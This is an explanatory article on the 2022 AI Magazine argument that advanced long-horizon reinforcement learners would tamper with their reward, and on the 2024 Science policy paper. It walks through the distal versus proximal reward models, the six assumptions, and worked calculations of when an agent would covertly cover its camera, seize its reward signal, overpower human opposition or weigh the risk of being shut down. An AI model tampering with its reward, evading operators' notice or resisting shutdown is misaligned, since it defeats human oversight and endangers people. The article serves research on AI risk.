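# The argument that advanced AI would take control of its own reward, in AI Magazine (2022) and Science (2024)

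## Reward-maximizing agents and the two papers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to act in ways that maximize a numerical signal, the reward. Engineers have used it to build programs that beat people at chess and Go. Since at least 2005, researchers have worried that a capable enough program might collect more reward by taking over the process that delivers it than by doing the work its designers wanted. They call this reward tampering, or wireheading. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argued that, under six stated assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent planning over the long term would tamper with its reward, with catastrophic results for humanity. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that no one can safely test sufficiently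 capable agents of this sort and that no one should build them.

### How a reinforcement learner chooses

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, quoted in *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023), defines reinforcement learning as "learning what to do", which means learning which action to take in each situation to maximize reward. A program, called the agent, takes actions and receives observations, such as a camera image, along with a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far, and the problem is to find a policy that brings in a lot of reward.

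*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small toy grid world in which the agent pushes diamonds and rocks around. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so three diamonds and one rock give a reward of 2 for every step they stay there. An agent that does not already have this formula must infer from the rewards alone that diamonds are good.

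Inferring how actions lead to reward is the hard part, and the problem is older than computers. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter trace it to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to a succession of patients to cure as many as possible. Choosing a treatment is the action and a cured patient is the reward. At first the doctor does not know how well each treatment works, and can find out only by treating people. The statistician Peter Whittle remarked that the problem so drained Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as sabotage.

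An agent uses such experience to build a world-model, which represents how its actions lead to later observations and rewards. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes this step as ordinary prediction, in which the agent fits a model to its record of past actions and what followed them, then uses it to forecast what would follow the actions it is considering.

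Then it chooses. Write R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₘ for the rewards at successive steps, where m is the last step the agent counts. For each course of action the agent uses its world-model to estimate the expected value of

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ

with every possible outcome weighted by its probability, and it takes the course with the highest total. The number m is the agent's horizon, and a great deal hangs on it. Suppose one action pays 1 at once and nothing afterwards, while another pays nothing at once but has an even chance of opening a stream of 1s over the following ten steps. The second action has an expected total of 5. An agent with a horizon of one step takes the first action anyway, because it does not count what comes later; an agent with a horizon of eleven steps takes the second. Researchers call an agent with a very short horizon myopic.

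The 2022 argument concerns only agents in unknown environments, meaning settings whose workings the agent must learn. Chess is different because designers can write its rules into a program, so the program doesn't have to learn what each move does and only has to work out which moves are good. Cohen told Hear This Idea that for this reason "optimal control" might be a better name than reinforcement learning for what DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero do. The rules don't specify how an opponent will reply, and the programs deal with that by playing against themselves. As Cohen put it, "I don't have a program for the real world," so nobody can do the same for an agent that has to run a business or treat a patient.

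Such an agent also has to learn where its reward physically comes from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a process in which a person's rating is stored in a computer's memory, and the training procedure reads it from there to update the policy. If designers replace the person with a program that computes reward from observations, the result is still stored in memory. Each link in this process is an object in the world, and an agent acting in the same world might be able to alter it. The paper compares this to training a bear cub by rewarding it with fish, which works until the cub is a grown grizzly that understands its own strength.

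### The idea before 2022

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, traces wireheading to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats electrically stimulate the reward centre of their own brains by pushing a bar. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats kept pushing until they forgot to eat and sleep.

AIXI, the subject of Marcus Hutter's 2005 book, is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. It is a reinforcement learner that begins with almost no knowledge of the world and can learn and plan in any environment where learning and planning are possible. According to Hibbard, Hutter observed in the book that AIXI, or any other advanced AI that gets its reward from people, might increase that reward by manipulating or threatening them. He treated this as a possibility to investigate. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he listed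 whether AIXI would manipulate its teacher among the questions whose answers probably depend on its upbringing. He also asked whether AIXI would hack its own reward system, which he likened to taking drugs, and answered "Likely no", because the agent would die of it and so collect little reward in the long run.

He also pointed readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who reached the opposite conclusion. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, and showed that a reinforcement learner would choose to use it. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued more bluntly that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals.

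The most systematic treatment came from Tom Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, all at DeepMind. They define reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process itself, and distinguish it from reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward without changing the process. A cleaning robot rewarded for each gram of dust it collects is gaming if it empties its bag onto the floor and sweeps the dust up again, but tampering if it rewrites the program that counts the grams. They divide tampering into two kinds. In the first, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. In the second, it leaves the program alone and corrupts its input, for instance by feeding it a false picture of the world.

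Everitt and colleagues ask whether tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning a means to reward. By their definition, it is one if the agent can tamper and doing so would raise the reward it observes. They draw the agent's situation as a diagram of arrows from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's decisions through some item to the reward, the agent has no reason to meddle with that item. But an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another, so they note that a diagram can prove that an instrumental goal is absent but not that it is present. Although they expected reinforcement learners often to have an incentive to tamper, they could prove only that certain designs remove it.

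Cohen's earlier paper *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) had already stated that an agent could "intervene in the provision of its own reward" if it took over the world and neutralized everyone who threatened it. The title of the 2022 paper comes from this phrase. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviewed the arguments that learners like AIXI would seek unlimited power to intervene in their own reward, and constructed a variant that learns not to.

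### The two papers

The 2022 article appeared on 29 August in *AI Magazine*, volume 43, issue 3, pages 282 to 293. The magazine belongs to a scholarly society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Cohen describes the article as peer-reviewed. He was then a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford under Michael Osborne, the third author. Hutter was a professor of computer science at the Australian National University. They write about AI more advanced than any that existed, so they offer an argument and no experiment.

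Cohen and colleagues write in the published abstract that, given a few assumptions, an advanced agent with a learned goal will encounter ambiguity in its data about what that goal is, and that this ambiguity will lead it to intervene in whatever arrangement people have made for informing it of the goal. The abstract goes no further than this tampering. The AAAI's page for the article has a different abstract, which refers to "a formal idealized agent" and does not mention assumptions. Cohen and Hutter addressed the consequences for people elsewhere, in The Decoder, where they concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

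The second paper appeared in *Science* on 5 April 2024 (volume 384, pages 36 to 38). It is a Policy Forum, the journal's format for short policy pieces, though the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's research catalogue lists it as a peer-reviewed article. By then Cohen had moved to Berkeley to work with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. He wrote the paper with Russell, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and two legal scholars, Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield. In the one-sentence abstract, they call for governance frameworks to address the prospect of AI systems that nobody can test safely. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, mainly reinforcement learners with long horizons, and want governments to prevent the most capable ones from being built.

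### The six assumptions

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay written for a prize offered by a philanthropic body called the Future Fund, Cohen called the 2022 article the only peer-reviewed argument that an existential catastrophe from AI is likely. He was judging his own work while competing for a prize, and whether the claim holds depends heavily on what "likely" means. But the article does differ from most earlier work. Hutter had posed questions, and Everitt and colleagues had a method that could only rule incentives out, whereas the 2022 article argues that catastrophe is likely if a list of conditions holds.

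According to Cohen, the new step comes before any tampering. He told the University of Oxford, for its article *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, that an advanced agent will have to ask how its rewards depend on its actions, and that it can be expected to notice any possible answers that people can think of. Suppose an agent gets reward when its camera detects a smiling person. The reward could depend on the person's smile, which is what the designers care about, or on the signal from the camera. Cohen and his co-authors call the first hypothesis the distal model, or μdist, and the second the proximal model, or μprox. The paper's own example is simpler, an imaginary box that displays how good the world is. They argue that the agent would take both hypotheses seriously, test them, and end up acting on the proximal one.

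They also reply to Hutter's "Likely no" of 2012. A drug harms the addict's judgement, but an agent that has glued a photograph of a smiling face over its camera reasons as well as before. If it plans over the long term, it will use that ability to protect the photograph.

The conditions, in plain words adapted from Cohen's essay, are these:

| | Assumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its unknown environment works at least as well as a human does. |
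| 2 | An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands what it would gain and lose by learning more, and probably acts rationally on that understanding. |
| 3 | An advanced agent probably has no large inductive bias (a preference that precedes the evidence) for the distal model over the proximal one. |
| 4 | Experiments that tell the two models apart are possible, and they cost little whichever model is true. |
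| 5 | If no conceivable theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less than optimal opponent at a game, if the game is winnable. |

Assumptions 1 to 4 support the claim that the agent would test where its reward comes from. Assumptions 5 and 6 concern whether it could then secure the source of that reward against human opposition. Several of the assumptions include the word "probably", which is one reason the argument's conclusion is only "likely".

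The agent must also be learning about an unknown environment and planning over the long term, but these conditions are not on the list because they define the kind of agent under discussion. Cohen explains "sufficiently advanced" as capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to, and he does not expect AI of merely human ability to pose an existential risk except by helping people build something stronger. Whether the argument is sound is therefore a separate question from how likely anyone is to build such an agent. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the argument moves uncertainty about the future into its assumptions, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to say which assumption will fail.

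## Two explanations an agent can give for its reward

Cohen and his co-authors use a thought experiment in which the designers reward exactly the right thing, so they can't explain a camera-fed agent's misbehavior by saying they chose the wrong thing to reward.

### The magic box

Suppose the designers of a reinforcement learner have a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is as good as the world could be. The box is never wrong, and the designers use its number as the agent's reward. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that assuming the box is never wrong ignores a real difficulty, since any actual report on the state of the world might be flawed.

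Cohen responded to the suggestion that people could simply tell the agent to make the world better. He said that an agent has actions and observations, and that a sentence typed into the computer does not select an action by itself. Someone has to write the program that turns the sentence into choices. He had seen no convincing proposal for one, though he did not call it impossible. Chatbots now routinely follow typed instructions, but they learned to do so from human text and from ratings that developers supplied, and those ratings also had to reach the system through some physical channel.

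The number on the box reaches the agent through a physical system. The designers point a camera at the display, run character-recognition software on the image, and pass the result to the agent as its reward. Cohen says the same would be true of economic data sent over the internet, because some physical system would still stand between the feature of the world people care about and the number the agent receives.

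The agent now needs a world-model that accounts for its past rewards, and the two hypotheses about the smiling person have counterparts here:

- **The distal model, μdist:** reward equals the number the box displays.
- **The proximal model, μprox:** reward equals the number the camera sees.

The names describe how far each supposed source of reward is from the agent's own computation. Cohen took them from the problem of distal content in philosophy, which asks, roughly, why seeing a tree is about the tree and not the pattern of light on the eye. Other models place the source between the camera and the agent, such as the number sent down a particular wire after the software has processed the image. Cohen sets these aside to keep the example simple.

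Suppose the box showed 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45 on three successive steps and the camera had a clear view. The agent's rewards were 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45, and both models get all three right. A thousand more steps would add a thousand more agreements. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, set out the standard way for an idealized agent to learn from such a record. The agent gives each world-model a starting weight, then multiplies it by the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. For two models this comes to

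odds afterwards = odds at the start × P(record | μdist) / P(record | μprox)

Both models assign the record the same probability, so the fraction equals 1 and the agent's initial odds never change. An agent that starts out considering the distal model 100 times more likely still does after a million rewards, and one that starts at even odds stays there.

The two models agree only while nothing comes between the box and the camera. If someone held up a sheet of paper with a different number on it, the agent would receive the number on the paper, and an agent that arranged this for itself would find the distal model, μdist, false. Until then, Cohen says, people should call the two models equally correct. No test can refute μprox, since every reward reaches the agent through the signal. In the abstract on the AAAI's page, Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message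 from the referent". The message is the reward, and the referent is whatever in the world the designers meant to praise by sending it. The agent may conclude that the designers were pleased by the sending itself.

An agent certain of μdist would try to raise the number on the box, which by assumption means improving the world. Cohen accepts that it might seek power to do this. He dislikes the term "specification gaming", a common name for what Everitt and colleagues call reward gaming, because it implies that more careful designers could have specified the right reward. The designers in the magic box case did specify the right reward, and μprox still fits the data.

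### The same ambiguity without the box

Suppose a person sits at a computer and types in a number for how satisfied they are with an agent's work, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent could model its reward as the person's satisfaction (the distal model) or as the number entered at the keyboard (the proximal model). If the person has always reported honestly and nobody else has touched the keyboard, both models fit the agent's past rewards.

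Before the magic box example appeared, Cohen and Hutter imagined an agent with such a wide range of world-models that some contain a highly detailed simulation of the real world. In one model, reward is the number someone enters at a certain keyboard in the simulated Oxford, or a simple function of what a camera there records. In another, reward is how satisfied the simulated operators are. Cohen and Hutter argue that if a real operator in Oxford is typing in the rewards, the agent will come to give the keyboard model significant weight. They call the satisfaction model "more benign". Cohen told Hear This Idea that this is because the operators might not be satisfied if the agent took over the world to keep them satisfied.

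Replacing the infallible box with a person makes the distal model less likely, because people mistype, misjudge and flatter. Whenever the typed number differs from the person's real satisfaction, the reward matches the typed number. The fraction in the formula then drops below 1, and the odds shift towards the proximal model without any action by the agent.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes a still more proximal model. In this paper by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, an operator gives an agent rewards in a closed room. The rewards are settled by the time the operator leaves, but they are stored in a computer's memory. The agent might suppose that its true reward is the stored value, and wonder whether tricking the operator could later get that memory cell altered. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model predicts as accurately as the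 one in which reward is what the operator gave. Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter conclude that a reassuring causal diagram, like those Everitt and colleagues draw, does not guarantee reassuring behaviour, because the diagram shows how the situation really works, while the agent plans with the model it has learned.

Cohen said on Hear This Idea that past arguments about AI risk had left out the fact that both models are viable, though his own earlier papers had included it.

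The message can be a label instead of a number. Cohen describes a program that learns from labelled examples which statements are true. It might take "true" to mean actually true, or that a person would judge the statement true, or that someone pressed the right buttons on the right keyboard. Flawless labels fit all three readings, but a single mistaken label rules out the first. Designers could avoid mistakes by labelling only obvious statements, but then the program might learn that "true" means "obvious". Cohen says much the same of assistance games, in which an agent learns what a person wants by watching their choices.

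### Assumption 3

The record does not change the odds between the two models, so the argument depends on the agent's initial odds. Assumption 3 holds that an advanced agent "is not likely to have a large inductive bias against" the proximal model, μprox, in favour of the distal one, μdist. Cohen's full wording describes μprox as a hypothetical goal about the physical implementation of reward, or of any other observation that informs the agent of its goal, and μdist as the goal that people want the agent to learn.

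An agent that thought the distal model ten times as plausible as the proximal one would normally still satisfy this assumption. The assumption fails only if the agent's bias is so strong that it discards the proximal model without checking. How strong the bias must be depends on what the agent stands to gain. In Cohen's extreme example, an agent thinks one hypothesis a billion times likelier than another and cares about only its next five rewards, so it clearly shouldn't bother to find out which is true. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe the condition for general readers as the absence of "strong innate convictions" about what look like minor details of the world.

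One common source of inductive bias is a preference for simple hypotheses. In the theory behind AIXI, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its starting weight. Ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand, and thirty by a factor of about a billion. Cohen defends Assumption 3 in roughly these terms, by asking how much more an agent would have to specify to hold the proximal model.

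Cohen expects the assumption to fail for a chess program, whose proximal model would be much more complicated than its distal one. If an agent has only ever observed chess boards and played chess, its distal model is simply that the world is a chess board and reward comes from winning. The proximal model would require it to represent the planet Earth, a computer on it that is simulating a chess game, and a memory cell in that computer that tracks whether the game has been won. Nothing the agent has observed requires any of that. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that an agent planning rationally would spend no time on the question and would take the distal model as given. It would also struggle to test the two models, since it can only make chess moves.

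So the assumption can hold in one setting and fail in another, even for the same agent. Cohen expects it to hold where the agent's work already requires a detailed model of the real world. An agent that has to understand computers, cameras and how people connect them already has most of the proximal model. To define reward as the number the camera records, it only has to point to something it already represents, so the gap that was enormous in chess shrinks to a few bits.

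He gives another reason to expect such agents. Developers already build many AI systems on models that someone else has trained on large amounts of data, and he thinks they will do the same with world-models. An advanced agent would then start with a general account of the real world and build on it, so even an agent with a narrow job would already know about cameras and memory cells. Today's practice of building agents on top of large language models partly matches his prediction.

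People might be able to keep advanced agents in small artificial worlds, where the chess reasoning protects them. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, do useful work without dealing with the wider world. Cohen replies that in such cases a person saw that solving a small problem would be useful outside it. An AI strong enough to be dangerous could find these problems better than people can, so operators with real-world goals would have little reason to confine it to one.

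His last defence, which I find the weakest, concerns open-mindedness. Rejecting a reasonable hypothesis without evidence is close to what people mean by dogmatism, which tends to make people worse at many things. An agent that rejected the proximal model without evidence would probably reject other reasonable ideas too, and would be less capable as a result.

The dogmatism he describes is a general habit. But a designer who wanted to protect an agent would need it to be dogmatic about only one question, and nothing he says rules that out.

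The argument from description length is stronger, but it makes a large gap unlikely only for agents that weigh hypotheses by how long they take to describe. Engineers train neural networks by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and the resulting preferences need not follow description length. A network trained on human writing also already has concepts of what people want, which makes the distal model simple to represent too. That fits Assumption 3, which requires only that neither model be strongly favored over the other, but whether the assumption holds depends heavily on details of training that a general argument can't supply.

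### Marking some rewards as false

One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea proposed an obvious remedy. During training, the designers could put a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and tell the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. The agent would learn that its goal is something other than what the camera sees.

Cohen's answer depends on how people would tell the agent that a reward is false. Suppose they do it by pressing a button that sends a signal to the computer. The distal model stays the same, but the proximal model becomes "reward is the number the camera sees, as long as nobody is pressing the button". When someone is pressing it, the proximal model can predict anything, because the agent gets no valid reward to compare with the prediction.

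| Situation | Box shows | Camera sees | Distal model predicts | Amended proximal model predicts | Reward that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper over camera, button pressed | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | anything | none |
| Paper over camera, button not pressed | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Training with marked examples covers the first two rows, and both models fit them. The models differ only in the third row, which the designers never show the agent. Repeating the second row doesn't help much either, because one added condition covers every press of the button. Under the halving rule, a condition that takes five bits to describe would reduce the proximal model's prior weight only once, by a factor of 32.

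The designers might go further and send the correct reward, 0.4, while the paper is in place. That would refute the model in which reward is what the camera sees. But the correction has to come from somewhere, perhaps a person who types in the number on the box, and the agent could then model reward as whatever value ends up stored in memory. This model, the one from the closed room, fits the corrected data perfectly.

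Cohen said that each such move might make the proximal model "a bit more complex", and that with enough of them designers could perhaps raise its relative complexity as far as they liked, until the agent never considered it. He wanted other researchers to work out whether this was reasonable. Another interviewer had suggested making the equipment harder to tamper with, but Cohen saw that as a different aim. He thought tampering was already very hard, since success would require taking over the world, and that the button was there to obscure the process that delivers reward.

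### Whether training could create the needed bias

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter have shown in theory that a designer can build in a bias of this general kind. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, the agent and its operator share a sealed room, and the agent counts only the rewards it gets before the operator leaves. To make the agent favour models in which nothing outside the room affects those rewards, the authors penalized memory. If a model needs ℓ cells of memory to work out the rewards while the door is shut, its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With β at 0.1, a model that needs ten more cells than its rival starts with one ten-billionth of the rival's weight. A model that also tracks events outside the room should need more cells. The authors prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability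 that the agent eventually settles on harmless models for good approaches 1.

The proof assumes, without proving it, that every sufficiently accurate harmful model uses more memory than the true one. As evidence, the paper reports that memory use rose with the size of the environment among programs that had scored above the median on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning. The paper calls this a proof of concept. No computer could run the idealized agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The method also relies on the sealed room. An agent outside it would have to follow the wider world to predict its reward on either model, so a penalty on memory would give it no reason to prefer the distal one.

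Ordinary training sometimes commits a system to one of several explanations that all fit its experience. The interviewers raised a standard example, a video game in which the agent earns reward for reaching a star that is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. When the designers move the star, the agent may still head right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It shows that a strong bias can arise without anyone intending it, which counts against Assumption 3 for some trained systems. But this should not reassure designers much, because the bias in the example favored the wrong explanation. Cohen thinks such failures will limit how capable an agent can become, since a better agent would try the more likely explanation and change course if it got no reward. He notes that in some of these experiments the agent can't do that, because it no longer sees its reward after training.

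An inductive bias could also fail to protect people by favouring the wrong link in the chain between a person's satisfaction and the agent's reward. Cohen describes a chatbot that is certain its reward consists in hearing a person say "perfect, that's great". This is an enormous inductive bias, but the chatbot could still tamper with what its microphone picks up, because hearing those words is itself a physical event. To protect anyone, the bias would have to favour the person's actual satisfaction over any physical signal of it, whether in the camera, the wire or the memory cell.

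Some critics reject this framing and argue that trained agents do not pursue reward. Cohen treats many of their examples as cases where Assumption 3 fails. In his terms, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" has an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. He prefers this wording because it leads to the practical questions of how large the bias is and how a designer could create or detect it.

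He roughly estimated how often Assumption 3 would fail among very advanced agents whose operators make no effort to avoid his assumptions. He gave a 25 percent chance that it fails for at least 35 percent of these agents, a 10 percent chance that it fails for at least 75 percent, and a 3 percent chance that it fails for at least 90 percent. He deliberately chose optimistic figures, so his real estimates were lower. The figures are judgements, not based on measurements of trained systems.

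## When an agent would test the two explanations

If an agent gives weight to both the distal and the proximal model, the same action will often be best under both. When it can't interfere with the camera, it can only raise the number the camera sees by raising the number on the box. Once it can intervene between the box and the camera, the best action is to carry on with the work under the distal model, but to take control of the signal under the proximal model. Assumptions 2 and 4 concern whether the agent would first find out which model is right.

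### The paper and the camera

In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe a test that needs only a piece of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.7, and the agent has a sheet with a 1 written on it placed between the box and the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.7, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives a reward of 1.

The designers could have predicted this result because they wired the equipment. The agent could not, because its whole record fitted both models. The new reward contradicts the distal model's prediction, so the agent can now update the odds. Suppose it began at 9 to 1 in favour of the distal model, and that the distal model allows one chance in a thousand of a reward of 1 here, perhaps through a software error. The odds fall to 0.009 to 1, and the agent's confidence in the proximal model rises from 10 percent to about 99 percent. A second test with another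 number would remove most of the remaining doubt.

If the paper had made no difference, perhaps because the designers had run a cable straight from the box to the computer, the agent would have dropped the camera model. But it could have formed a new proximal model about the number travelling down the cable, so no test rules out every model of this kind.

The test with the paper rules out only a claim about where reward comes from. It does not show that the designers stopped caring about the box. A person in the agent's place might think, "I fooled the equipment, so that 1 doesn't count." This thought would not change what the agent in Cohen's argument does, because that agent chooses actions by the reward it expects to receive, and it did receive the 1. Whether trained systems choose actions that way is a separate dispute.

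### What a test is worth

Assumption 2 is that an advanced agent planning under uncertainty probably understands what it could gain and lose by learning, and probably acts rationally on that understanding. The doctor in William Thompson's 1933 problem faces the same tradeoff when choosing between two treatments. Trying the less promising one may deprive one patient of a cure, but if it turns out to be better, every later patient benefits. The trial is therefore worth more when more patients are waiting.

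The following illustration is this reference's own, and its numbers do not come from Cohen. An agent earns 0.7 a step from its ordinary work. If the proximal model is true, it could take control of the signal and earn 1.0 a step, which is 0.3 more. A test takes one step and costs at most 0.7, the whole of that step's reward. If the agent gives the proximal model probability p and has N steps left in its horizon, then

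expected net gain from testing = p × 0.3 × (N − 1) − 0.7

With p at 0.1 and 10,000 steps to go, the net gain from testing is about 300, so the agent tests. With 5 steps to go, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.12, which is less than the agent loses by testing, so it doesn't test. The benefit is 0.69 at 24 steps and 0.72 at 25, and testing becomes worthwhile at 25. At 10,000 steps, testing is worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above about 1 in 4,300.

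Each of the following changes stops the test, and each corresponds to the failure of an assumption.

| Change | p | Steps left | Cost of test | Expected benefit | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent tests) | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 300 | none |
| Short horizon | 0.1 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 4 |
| Very strong bias towards the distal model | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.003 | 3 |
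| Test takes 1,000 steps with no reward | 0.1 | 10,000 | 700 | 270 | 4 |
| Agent could never control the signal | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 0 | 5 or 6 |
| Agent does not act on the calculation | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 300 | 2 |

A short horizon falls under Assumption 4 because, as Cohen told Hear This Idea, an experiment takes up a larger fraction of the time a myopic agent cares about. In the illustration, the agent loses 0.7 by testing under either horizon, but the test uses a fifth of the short horizon and one ten-thousandth of the long one.

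The illustration also assumes that an agent that finds the proximal model to be true is certain to succeed in taking control, and loses nothing by doing so. If its chance of success is only 1 in 100, and a failed attempt does it no harm, the expected benefit falls from 300 to 3, which still makes up for what it loses by testing. For an agent with a long horizon, testing stops being worthwhile only when the numbers are very unfavourable.

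Cohen believes Assumption 2 mainly because he thinks it is hard to act extremely competently in the world without choosing sensibly what to learn about. Engineers might program an agent to make this choice explicitly, or training might search through policies until it finds one that does something equivalent. An interviewer on Hear This Idea asked whether the assumption needed stating, since it seemed to follow from the agent's competence. Cohen replied that he could not take it for granted because he had deliberately designed an agent that violates it, a pessimistic one that expects the worst plausible outcome from each course of action. He thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce agents that satisfy the assumption unless someone makes a special effort to avoid it.

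By his own figures, this assumption is nevertheless more likely to fail than any other. On the same optimistic basis as his figures for Assumption 3, he gave a 40 percent chance that Assumption 2 fails in at least 40 percent of very advanced agents, a 10 percent chance that it fails in at least 80 percent, and a 5 percent chance that it fails in at least 90 percent. One reason it might fail is that developers commonly train a program to imitate people first, then penalize it for straying far from that imitation as it learns to earn reward. Such a program will skip some worthwhile tests because a person would not think of running them. Cohen expects developers to find this practice much less useful once reinforcement learners generally surpass people.

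### Whether a test is cheap

Assumption 4 is that the agent gives up little by testing, whichever model is true. In the magic box example, the agent can put up a paper with a 1 on it and keep working as usual. It would then expect its usual reward of 0.7 under the distal model and 1 under the proximal model, so it would expect to lose no reward under either and give up only the effort of putting up the paper.

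Cohen defends the assumption for other settings by arguing that testing has a high cost only if nothing the agent could do would test the explanations at low cost. When the agent is extremely capable, he thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims the cost would be high. He doubts that operators will have "the power and brilliance" to rule out every low-cost experiment. The argument is strongest for agents that can do many different things.

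But an agent may lose more by testing than the reward for the step the test takes. Cohen told Hear This Idea that people would shut down an agent that did anything alarming before it was powerful enough to stop them. Operators who find a sheet of paper over the camera might well shut the agent down, and it would then lose every later reward.

In the illustration, suppose the agent gives probability q to a third model, in which any interference with the signal gets it shut down and its reward is 0 from then on. With 10,000 steps left, the expected loss from testing is q × 0.7 × 9,999, or about 7,000q. The expected benefit is 300, so testing is no longer worthwhile once q passes about 4 percent. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the loss grows in step with the benefit. Cohen's wording of Assumption 4 refers to the loss "according to both" models, which leaves out the third. An agent could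 therefore satisfy Assumptions 2, 3 and 4 as he words them and still leave the camera alone.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that something similar can happen to AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner. For any policy that a computer could carry out, they construct a set of starting weights, which they call the dogmatic prior, that keeps AIXI following that policy. Most of the weight goes to a hypothesis on which the world behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect until AIXI departs from the policy, after which its reward is 0 forever. They call this "going to hell". While AIXI follows the policy, this hypothesis predicts the same things as its other beliefs, so the evidence never counts against it. Similarly, the distal and proximal models make the same predictions before anyone holds up the paper, so the evidence until then can't favor either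 one.

Leike and Hutter's proof lets the designer choose how firmly AIXI holds to the policy. In one case, AIXI gives the hell hypothesis a weight of about 91 percent and expects an average reward of at most about 0.09 from disobeying. It then obeys as long as it expects the policy to yield an average of more than 0.1, so it disobeys only when it has little to lose. They chose the weights to make AIXI fail, so the result does not suggest that real agents will be this timid. But it shows that even flawless planning does not guarantee that an agent will ever run an informative test.

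A designer can fix this by building in extra exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, with probability equal to that hypothesis's current weight. It acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true, then picks again. An agent that gave the proximal model a weight of 0.1 would act on it about one time in ten. It would probably put something in front of the camera eventually, without making the calculation that Assumption 2 describes.

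Too much exploration is dangerous as well. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because something it has stopped trying might have become the best option. They proved that, as a result, every event either happens eventually or passes permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it can no longer do anything that would destroy it. Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any situation to any other, so that no mistake is permanent.

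The proof depends on what they call the No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever. In the 2022 article's scenario, successful reward tampering would do that, so the general theorem does not strictly apply. They add, however, that their results hold for every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time, whether or not the assumption is true.

The agent in the 2022 argument does not try everything. It runs a test only when it expects to gain more than it loses, so the 2020 theorem doesn't refute Assumption 4. The theorem does show that a learner can't generally count on having tests with little downside. How much an agent stands to lose from a test depends on the setting, especially on who is watching. Cohen's confidence is most reasonable for an agent that is much better at finding unobtrusive tests than its operators are at noticing them. The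 article is about agents capable of taking over the world, which may well have that advantage, but there is less reason to expect such tests from agents of roughly human ability.

### Agents that cannot run the test

After the article appeared, Cohen noticed that its argument requires a test to be possible, not just that the agent would lose little by running it, and some agents cannot run one. He wrote that he could have made the argument clearer by splitting Assumption 4 into two, one about whether such an experiment exists and one about how much the agent would lose by running it. His later wording of the assumption adds, in brackets, that such experiments are possible.

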